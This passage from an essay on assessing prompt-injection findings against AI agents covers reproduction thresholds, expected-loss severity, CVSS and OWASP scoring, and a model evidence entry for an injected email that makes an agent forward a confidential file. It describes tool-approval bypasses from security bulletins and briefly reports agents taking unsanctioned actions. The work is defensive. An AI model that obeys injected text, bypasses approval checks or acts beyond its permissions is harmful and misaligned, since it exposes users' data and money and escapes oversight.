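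A direct test covers only the route the tester calls. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) describes a similar bypass in python_repl, a Strands tool that runs Python code. The attacker's text could make the model pass the no-approval setting through batch, a tool that calls several tools at once. This flaw affected every version before 0.8.5, so developers who had installed the fix for the shell tool could still be vulnerable.

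The second bypass also depends on state, but predictably, because it works only when the same agent has both batch and python_repl. Testing each configuration directly would be enough to confirm this. AWS advised developers who could not update to remove one of the two tools. In the repaired version, python_repl takes the setting only from the operator's environment, so the model can't supply it in a tool call. At least for this route, that change is better evidence that the bypass is absent than any number of failed injections.

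AWS published three related bulletins in July and August 2026 about tools that let the model control something it should not have. In AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), the model could control the proxy for web requests in a tool that could restrict a credential to approved sites. In AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026), it could control the label that kept customers' memories apart, and in AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026), the connection details for a memory database. AWS described these as ordinary authorisation, access and request-forgery flaws. A company that searched only for "prompt injection" might overlook them, although the design mistake is much the same.

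Neither AWS bulletin on the consent checks gave a compliance rate. If AWS had required the full attack to work half the time, a completely broken check could have gone unrecorded because the model usually resisted the malicious text. The developer could then have exposed the flaw by switching to a less resistant model, without changing the tool.

### The case for a fixed threshold

Companies have practical reasons to set a reproduction threshold. Staff time is limited, and automated tools can produce reports much faster than people can check them. Microsoft warns in its guidelines that it may suspend researchers who submit many incomplete reports or reports that no person has validated. A threshold gives staff a simple reason to close a case and filters out many results that come from careless judging or from output describing an action the model didn't take.

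A company could reasonably accept a single success as proof of the effect when a planted secret or its own records confirm it, and demand repeated successes when the evidence is a screenshot or a chatbot's answer, which is easier to misread or fake.

Another argument for a published percentage is fairness. Researchers know in advance what they must show, whereas "reproducible" leaves room for one reviewer to try twice and another fifty times. But a percentage is fair only if everyone runs the same kind of trial, and enough of them. Otherwise luck could decide which of two researchers gets paid for the same discovery.

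An attack that succeeds often is also easier to retest after a repair. If it worked half the time, five clean trials would be fairly good evidence that the repair had some effect, whereas an attack that worked 5 per cent of the time would need 59. Retesting a rare attack is therefore more work, but the company is better placed to do it than the researcher because it can restore the system's state and automate the trials. It may also find a repeatable defect, such as a missing approval check, that it can test directly.

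### The case for accepting one verified success

Alternatively, the company can accept a report when it contains one verified success, and record the success rate beside it. This separates the claim that the attack can work from the claim about how often it works. It also preserves information the company may need later, for example if a new model makes a rare attack common.

Critics can reply that almost any model will do something harmful if a researcher tries enough times. Someone with a large computing budget could run a million attempts and submit the one that succeeded. A company that accepted every such report might spend its time on oddities that no real attacker would reproduce, and paying the full reward for one success would encourage such searches.

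Researchers can meet much of this objection by reporting the search as well as the success. They would state how many messages they tried and how many times they tried each, then measure the success rate in new trials. One success in a million attempts would still count as a success, but the company could distinguish it from one in twenty, prioritise the two reports differently and pay different amounts for them.

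A company can use different rules for accepting reports and paying for them. It could keep a 50 per cent threshold for its full reward and still record a verified attack that works 5 per cent of the time. But if it paid nothing for such reports, some researchers would stop sending them. A smaller reward would be a sensible compromise, similar to Microsoft's practice of paying a tenth of the usual amount for an incomplete report.

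On balance, a company can justify using a threshold to allocate money and staff time, provided it defines the trial, the starting state and the number of attempts. Even then, the threshold is not a defensible test of whether a weakness exists.

### A model evidence entry for the email agent

The following entry applies this approach to the hypothetical email test. The outside address in the injected message is new and appears nowhere else in the mailbox. One success in twenty runs with the message and none in twenty without it would not by themselves show that the message caused the leak. Sending the file to that address is much stronger evidence, because the agent could have found the address only in the message.

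| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Existence claim | An outsider's email can make the agent forward a confidential file outside the company. |
| Rate claim | 1 success in 20 trials (5 per cent), with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 24.9 per cent. This applies only to the message and starting state below. |
| Trial | One injected email, followed by one request to summarise the morning's mail. The trial ends when the agent gives its final reply. |
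| Success condition | The file's planted string arrives at the outside address. The tester wrote this condition before the first trial. |
| Verification | A program found the string in the outside mailbox. The tool log shows the agent reading the injected email, opening the file and sending it to the address in that email. |
| Control | 20 runs without the injected email. The agent completed the summary every time and never sent the file. |
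| Starting state | Saved copies of the mailbox, memory, system prompt, permissions and settings, with the exact model version. Memory contained no trusted contacts. The tester restored the state and changed the planted string before each trial. |
| Search history | The tester tried 12 draft messages once each and chose one. She then fixed the number of new trials at 20 and reported all of them. No trial was incomplete. |
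| Authority | The agent can read the whole mailbox, open attached files and send mail to any address without approval. |
| Repeatable defect | The sending tool accepts outside addresses without approval. The tester called it directly, without the model, and it delivered a harmless test message in 3 of 3 attempts. |
| Not tested | Other wordings, several emails in one session, memory that lists the attacker as a trusted contact, and other model versions. |
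| Severity | Assigned separately, from the agent's authority, the possible harm and the attacker's exposure. |
| Retest after a change to the model | Run new trials on the old and new versions. At least 59 clean trials on the new version would support a claim that this attack now works less than 5 per cent of the time. Search for new attacks as well. |
| Retest after a change to permissions | Call every tool that can send data out, directly and in each supported configuration, and confirm that each one refuses outside addresses without approval. |

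## When a rare failure of a powerful agent warrants a finding

The model entry for the email agent left severity for someone to assign separately. One way to assign it is to estimate the expected loss:

expected loss = success rate × exposure × damage

Exposure is the number of attempts the attacker gets, and damage is the average harm one success causes. Damage depends largely on the agent's authority, because an attacker who steers an agent can directly do only what its permissions allow.

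Suppose a company runs two AI systems. One is a chatbot that attackers can push into offensive answers in 60 per cent of attempts, and each success costs the company $500 in staff time and apologies. The other pays suppliers. Attacks on it succeed in only 0.5 per cent of attempts, but each success sends $2 million to the attacker.

| | Chatbot | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 60% | 0.5% |
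| Damage per success | $500 | $2 million |
| Expected loss per attempt | $300 | $10,000 |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts | over 99.9% | 39% |
| Expected loss over 100 attempts | $30,000 | $1 million |

The attack on the payment agent has 33 times the expected loss of the attack on the chatbot, yet under a 50 per cent reproduction threshold, only the attack on the chatbot would count as a finding. The two expected losses would be equal if the success rate against the payment agent fell to 0.015 per cent, or about 1 in 6,700.

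The bottom row assumes that every success does new damage. If the account holds only $2 million and the first success empties it, the expected loss over 100 attempts is 39 per cent of $2 million, or about $788,000.

These figures depend on how precisely the success rate is known. If the 0.5 per cent came from one success in 200 trials, the exact interval would run from 0.013 to 2.75 per cent, and the expected loss per attempt would range from about $250 to $55,000. The bottom of that range is slightly below the chatbot's $300. Ten successes in 2,000 trials would narrow the range of expected loss to roughly $5,000 to $18,000.

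The same reasoning supports CAISI's warning against ignoring the risk of data theft because its success rate is low. The 57 per cent average in CAISI's hijacking experiment gave sending a harmless email the same weight as holding the user's files to ransom. CAISI also singles out running a malicious script, which succeeded often and had severe consequences, since an attacker who can run a program on someone's computer can go on to other attacks.

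### How safeguards change the expected loss

The next table changes one thing at a time about the payment agent. The attacker has up to 100 attempts and stops after one success.

| Safeguard | Chance of a success | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | $2 million | $788,000 |
| Each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker locked out | 4.8% | $2 million | $96,000 |
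| The system locks the attacker out after five attempts | 2.5% | $2 million | $50,000 |
| The bank recovers 90% of the money | 39% | $200,000 | $79,000 |
| A person rejects 95% of malicious payments | 2.5% | $2 million | $49,000 |
| The payment system caps the agent's total spending at $20,000 | 39% | $20,000 | $7,900 |

Detection and lockout reduce exposure. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and a failed attempt gets the attacker locked out with probability d, the chance of a success before lockout is

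p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success (p) and each failure has a 10 per cent chance of being detected (d), the attacker has a 4.8 per cent chance of succeeding before being locked out. But d may be close to zero for an agent that reads email, because a failed injection can leave only an ordinary summary behind. Lockout also has to apply to the attacker and not just to one address, because someone with 20 email addresses and five attempts from each still has 100 attempts.

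Whether damage can be reversed depends on what kind it is. A bank may be able to recall a payment if someone reports it quickly, but once an outsider has read a confidential file, the disclosure is permanent.

Human approval lowers the attack's overall success rate, but how much depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer gets used to approving payments and rejects only half of the malicious ones, the chance of a success within 100 attempts rises from 2.5 to 22 per cent. An attacker can also word an invoice so that it looks routine. A tester should therefore measure the rejection rate on payments the attack produces, mixed in with normal ones.

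The reductions in the table are based on invented numbers, but the spending cap has an advantage that doesn't depend on them. The payment system enforces the cap whatever the attacker persuades the model to do, and a tester can check it by calling the payment tool directly. The cap has to limit the total as well as each payment, or the attacker can steal $2 million in small amounts.

### Weighing a missed failure against a false alarm

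Kaur uses costs to decide how much evidence a clean test must provide before a developer releases a system. The developer can make two mistakes, releasing an unsafe system or delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when

chance of unsafe × cost of a missed failure ≤ chance of safe × cost of a false alarm

Let L be the cost of a missed failure divided by the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives

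odds that the system is unsafe ≤ 1 / L

Because the likelihood ratio of a result multiplies the prior odds, the developer should release the system only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. In Kaur's claims table, this hundredfold shift takes 915 clean trials when the higher rate is 1 in 100 and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

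The required number of trials isn't very sensitive to the cost estimate. With even prior odds, raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of trials, whereas making the failure ten times rarer multiplies it by about ten. A developer can therefore use the rule without knowing whether a failure would cost $1 million or $3 million.

Kaur's usual comparison, between one rate and half that rate, doesn't suit the payment agent, because a rate of 0.25 per cent would still cost $5,000 per attempt. If the company will tolerate $300 per attempt, as it does for the chatbot, its acceptable rate is 0.015 per cent. With L at 100 and even prior odds, the company needs 948 clean trials to choose that rate over 0.5 per cent.

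If the attack succeeds once in 200 trials, that result is nearly 13 times as likely at a true success rate of 0.5 per cent as at 0.015 per cent, but only 1.2 times as likely at 0.5 per cent as at 0.25 per cent. How much a single failure should worry the company therefore depends on the rate it can tolerate, which in turn depends on how much damage a failure would do.

The same weighing of costs can tell a company when to investigate a reported failure. Investigation is worthwhile when

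chance that the report is right ≥ 1 / (1 + L)

Missing the payment agent's weakness costs an expected $788,000 over 100 attempts. If checking a false report wastes $2,000 of staff time, the ratio of the two costs, L, is 394, and a report is worth checking if it has at least about a 1 in 400 chance of being right.

This is a threshold for confidence in the report. The attack's success rate affects the threshold only through the expected loss. A payment recorded in the ledger can leave almost no doubt that the attack worked, even if it worked only once in 200 trials. A reproduction threshold wrongly makes a low success rate a reason to doubt the report.

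### A software flaw that took thousands of attempts

Security teams had to judge the severity of attacks that rarely succeed long before AI agents existed. A well-documented case is regreSSHion, a flaw that the security company Qualys disclosed in July 2024. It affected OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The flaw was a race condition, so an attack worked only if it interrupted the server at the right moment.

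According to Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024), an attacker needed about 10,000 tries on average to win the race condition. On what was then the current version of Debian Linux, the attacker also had to guess where the system had loaded some of its code, and was right only half the time. The success rate was therefore about 1 in 20,000 tries. A programme that required three successes in five trials would accept such an attack about once in 800 billion reviews.

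A single successful attack on the regreSSHion flaw in OpenSSH gave the attacker full control of the server without a password, because the flawed code ran with the highest privileges. The server accepted 100 connections every two minutes, so 20,000 tries took six to eight hours. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) counted more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution vulnerability in OpenSSH's server* rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10. Ubuntu's *What you need to know about regreSSHion* told users to update as soon as possible, while noting that a built-in protection made the race condition considerably harder to exploit.

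The researchers also attacked two older versions. Winning the race took about 10,000 tries on both, but the time this required depended on how quickly each version accepted connections. A version from 2006 accepted 10 every two minutes, so the attack took one to two days. A version from 2005 accepted 10 every ten minutes, so the attack took about a week.

The success rate depended heavily on the attackers' skill. At first the researchers never won the race against the 2005 version. Once they found a way to get more chances from each connection, they won in about a month, and better timing reduced that to a week. A tester who had stopped early could have reported in good faith that nobody could exploit the flaw in practice.

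The comparison with AI agents has limits. Qualys tested virtual machines on a fairly stable network and had not finished an attack on 64-bit systems, which have stronger protection. Its attempts were also very similar, whereas an agent may be vulnerable in one scenario but not in another. The case still shows that security teams will treat a flaw as severe at a success rate of 1 in 20,000 if an attacker can automate the attempts and a success gives control of the machine.

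### How CVSS 4.0 treats attacks that must be repeated

RegreSSHion's 8.1 is a score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Eclipse Foundation explains that version 3.1 classed an attack that needed multiple attempts as high complexity. Under that version's formula, a high-complexity attack that takes over a server from the internet without a password scores 8.1, and the same attack with low complexity scores 9.8. Needing thousands of attempts therefore lowered regreSSHion's score by at most 1.7 points.

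FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) moved repetition to a different part of the score. Attack Complexity now covers only the built-in defences an attacker must get around, and explicitly excludes the number of attempts. A new measure, Attack Requirements, covers conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. It is "Present" if, for example, the attacker has to win a race condition and may need to launch the attack several times. The security vendor Checkmarx gives regreSSHion that value.

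A prompt injection that depends on random sampling also seems to fit "Present", although FIRST's examples concern race conditions and the attacker's position on a network. The only other value is "None", so an attack that needs three tries gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that needs 20,000. An injection that works 95 per cent of the time might count as "None", which applies when an attacker can expect success in all or most cases.

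CVSS 4.0 also requires the assessor to assume that the system is in whatever configuration the attack needs. If attackers can hijack the payment agent only when a customer has turned off approvals, the assessor scores the vulnerability with approvals off. It is less clear whether a note in the agent's memory counts as configuration or as a condition under Attack Requirements.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. A customer can adjust the score with Environmental metrics, which account for safeguards such as the customer's own approval process, and Threat metrics, which account for known exploitation. None of these metrics is a success rate or a number of attempts, so a company that wants an expected loss has to estimate both itself.

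The scores may also separate attacks on AI models poorly. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks with CVSS and three other systems and found little variation between the attacks. They averaged scores from three language models of the time and checked the models' reasoning themselves. Averaging tends to hide differences, so it may explain part of the result. The attacks also came from the research literature and were not tied to particular products. The damage an injection can do depends on what the model is allowed to do, so the lack of a specific product may be another reason the scores were so similar.

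### How OWASP's score treats an unpredictable agent

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to add that missing context. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March, and it appears to be the latest. OWASP calculates the score in four steps:

1. Find the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score.
2. Give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and add them up. The factors are autonomy, tools, use of natural language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistent memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification.
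3. Calculate the uplift, which is (10 − base score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier. The multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.
4. Add the uplift to the base score and multiply by 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones or 0.67 for strong ones. Round to one decimal place.

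In one of OWASP's examples, an insider plants false information in a database that a public relations agent uses as its memory, and the agent leaks internal company data. The base score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06, so with no safeguards the final score is 8.9, the top of the High band.

Non-determinism adds 0.5 to the sum in this example because the agent varies somewhat in how it uses the planted information. If the agent varied more and non-determinism scored 1, the sum would be 8.0 and the final score 9.1, which is Critical. If the agent behaved identically every time and non-determinism scored 0, the final score would be 8.7. Greater unpredictability therefore raises the severity score, even if the attack works less often as a result.

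The factor measures how much the agent's behaviour varies, not how reliably an attack works. Attacks that succeed 5 per cent and 95 per cent of the time have equally variable outcomes, since the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 in both cases. OWASP has reason to count variation as a danger, because testers can't anticipate everything an unpredictable agent might do. But OWASP also asks assessors, in its introduction, to consider how likely a flaw is to trigger, and the formula has no term for that probability.

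A verified success can still affect the score. If the attack on the public relations agent were only theoretical, the multiplier of 0.50 would lower the score to 7.4. One working demonstration would raise it to 8.9, whether the attack worked once in 20 trials or in all 20. In practice, this difference will often disappear because OWASP advises assessors to use a multiplier of 0.97 by default.

The score accounts for authority better. An agent gets full marks for autonomy if it can act in important systems without a person's agreement, and full marks for tools if it has broad, powerful access. When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent's tools, autonomy and memory rather than focus on the original flaw. The expected-loss calculation suggests the same remedy for the payment agent.

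However, the score may count some of an agent's authority twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's ability to run code raises the CVSS base score and also earns full marks for tools. Strong safeguards can lower the final score by no more than a third. OWASP calls that limit provisional and argues that no safeguard can remove all the risk. It also warns that a difference in scores doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in harm. If a reviewer stops 95 per cent of malicious payments, an assessor therefore can't reduce the score by the same proportion.

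### "Every model fails sometimes"

One failure in 200 trials warrants a finding for the payment agent because a single wrong output can move $2 million without any further check. The company can change that even if it can't make the model perfect. If the finding were only that the model can fail, developers could reasonably object that any language model will eventually do something wrong.

Nor does the expected-loss argument require companies to eliminate every failure. A company can work out the rate it is willing to accept:

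acceptable rate = acceptable loss / (exposure × damage)

If the payment agent faces 10,000 attempts a year and the company will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a year, the highest acceptable failure rate is 1 in 20 million. A failure rate of 1 in a billion would mean an expected loss of $20 a year and would not need attention.

No test can establish such low rates. By the rule of three, the company would need 60 million trials without a failure to support a ceiling of 1 in 20 million. Capping losses at $20,000 per successful attack would make a rate of 1 in 200,000 acceptable, but demonstrating that rate would still take 600,000 trials without a failure. A payment system that sends money only to bank accounts the company has already verified would stop this attack whatever the model's failure rate. When the acceptable rate is too low to test, the finding should therefore recommend reducing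 the agent's authority.

### "The damage estimate is a guess"

The $2 million is an assumption, and anyone can make a weakness look serious by assuming a large enough loss. But a rough figure is often enough to rank two weaknesses. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, the payment agent's expected loss per attempt exceeds the chatbot's if a successful attack does more than $60,000 of damage, so the ranking would hold even if the $2 million estimate were 33 times too high.

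Damage may also be no harder to estimate than the success rate or exposure. After one success in 200 trials, the upper limit on the success rate is more than 200 times the lower limit. Exposure may be even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many people will attack a new product. To estimate damage, the company can look up the agent's payment limit and the account balance.

Some harms, such as the exposure of medical records, have no market price. A tester can describe these in words or place them in broad bands without inventing a dollar figure. FIRST tells assessors to limit the impact they claim to a reasonable final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. By that standard, a tester who has shown that the payment agent will send $10 to a stranger should not claim $2 million until she has checked that the payment tool would accept the larger amount.

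Expected loss can understate a risk as well. A certain loss of $10,000 and a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $2 million have the same expected value, but a small firm might survive only the first. Such a firm should also work out the largest loss it could bear and limit the agent's authority to less than that amount.

### "Nobody can read all these findings"

Low-rate findings could overwhelm reviewers, especially now that automated tools can run millions of attempts. Severity scores don't help if nearly every finding receives the same one. Of the first nine worked examples in OWASP's guide, three are Critical by CVSS alone and seven after the uplift.

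Ranking by expected loss separates the reports more widely. If the chatbot gave an offensive answer in 0.5 per cent of attempts, the expected loss would be $2.50 per attempt, against $10,000 for the payment agent at the same rate. The company could record the chatbot's failure and fix it when someone had time. It could also combine reports that trace back to the same defect, such as one unchecked payment tool.

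Researchers who want a larger reward have a reason to exaggerate damage and exposure, so the company should take those numbers from its own records. Even then, reviewers will spend time on some weaknesses that no attacker would have used. That time belongs on the false-alarm side of Kaur's comparison, and for a system with little authority it may be enough to justify ignoring rare failures.

### What a low-rate finding still needs

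A low success rate makes good evidence more important. If an attack works 0.5 per cent of the time, only 18 per cent of the successes reported by the earlier example's judge, with its specificity of 98 per cent, will be real. A low-rate finding therefore needs at least:

- one success that someone has confirmed from its effect, such as an entry in the payment ledger, with evidence that the attack caused it;
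- the full count of trials, with the confidence interval, starting state and search history, as in the email agent's model entry;
- proof of the authority involved, for example from calling the payment tool directly in a test account;
- the limits on exposure, including who can reach the agent, what each attempt costs and whether anyone would notice a failed one;
- the safeguards that were on during the test, and an estimate of damage with the reasons for it.

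Reporting the count also suits rare failures that involve no attacker. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

The tester can report an attack before she knows its precise success rate. If the payment agent sends money to an attacker in the twelfth trial, and the ledger confirms it, she should tell the company that day. She can then run the remaining trials to measure how often the attack works while the company lowers the payment limit.
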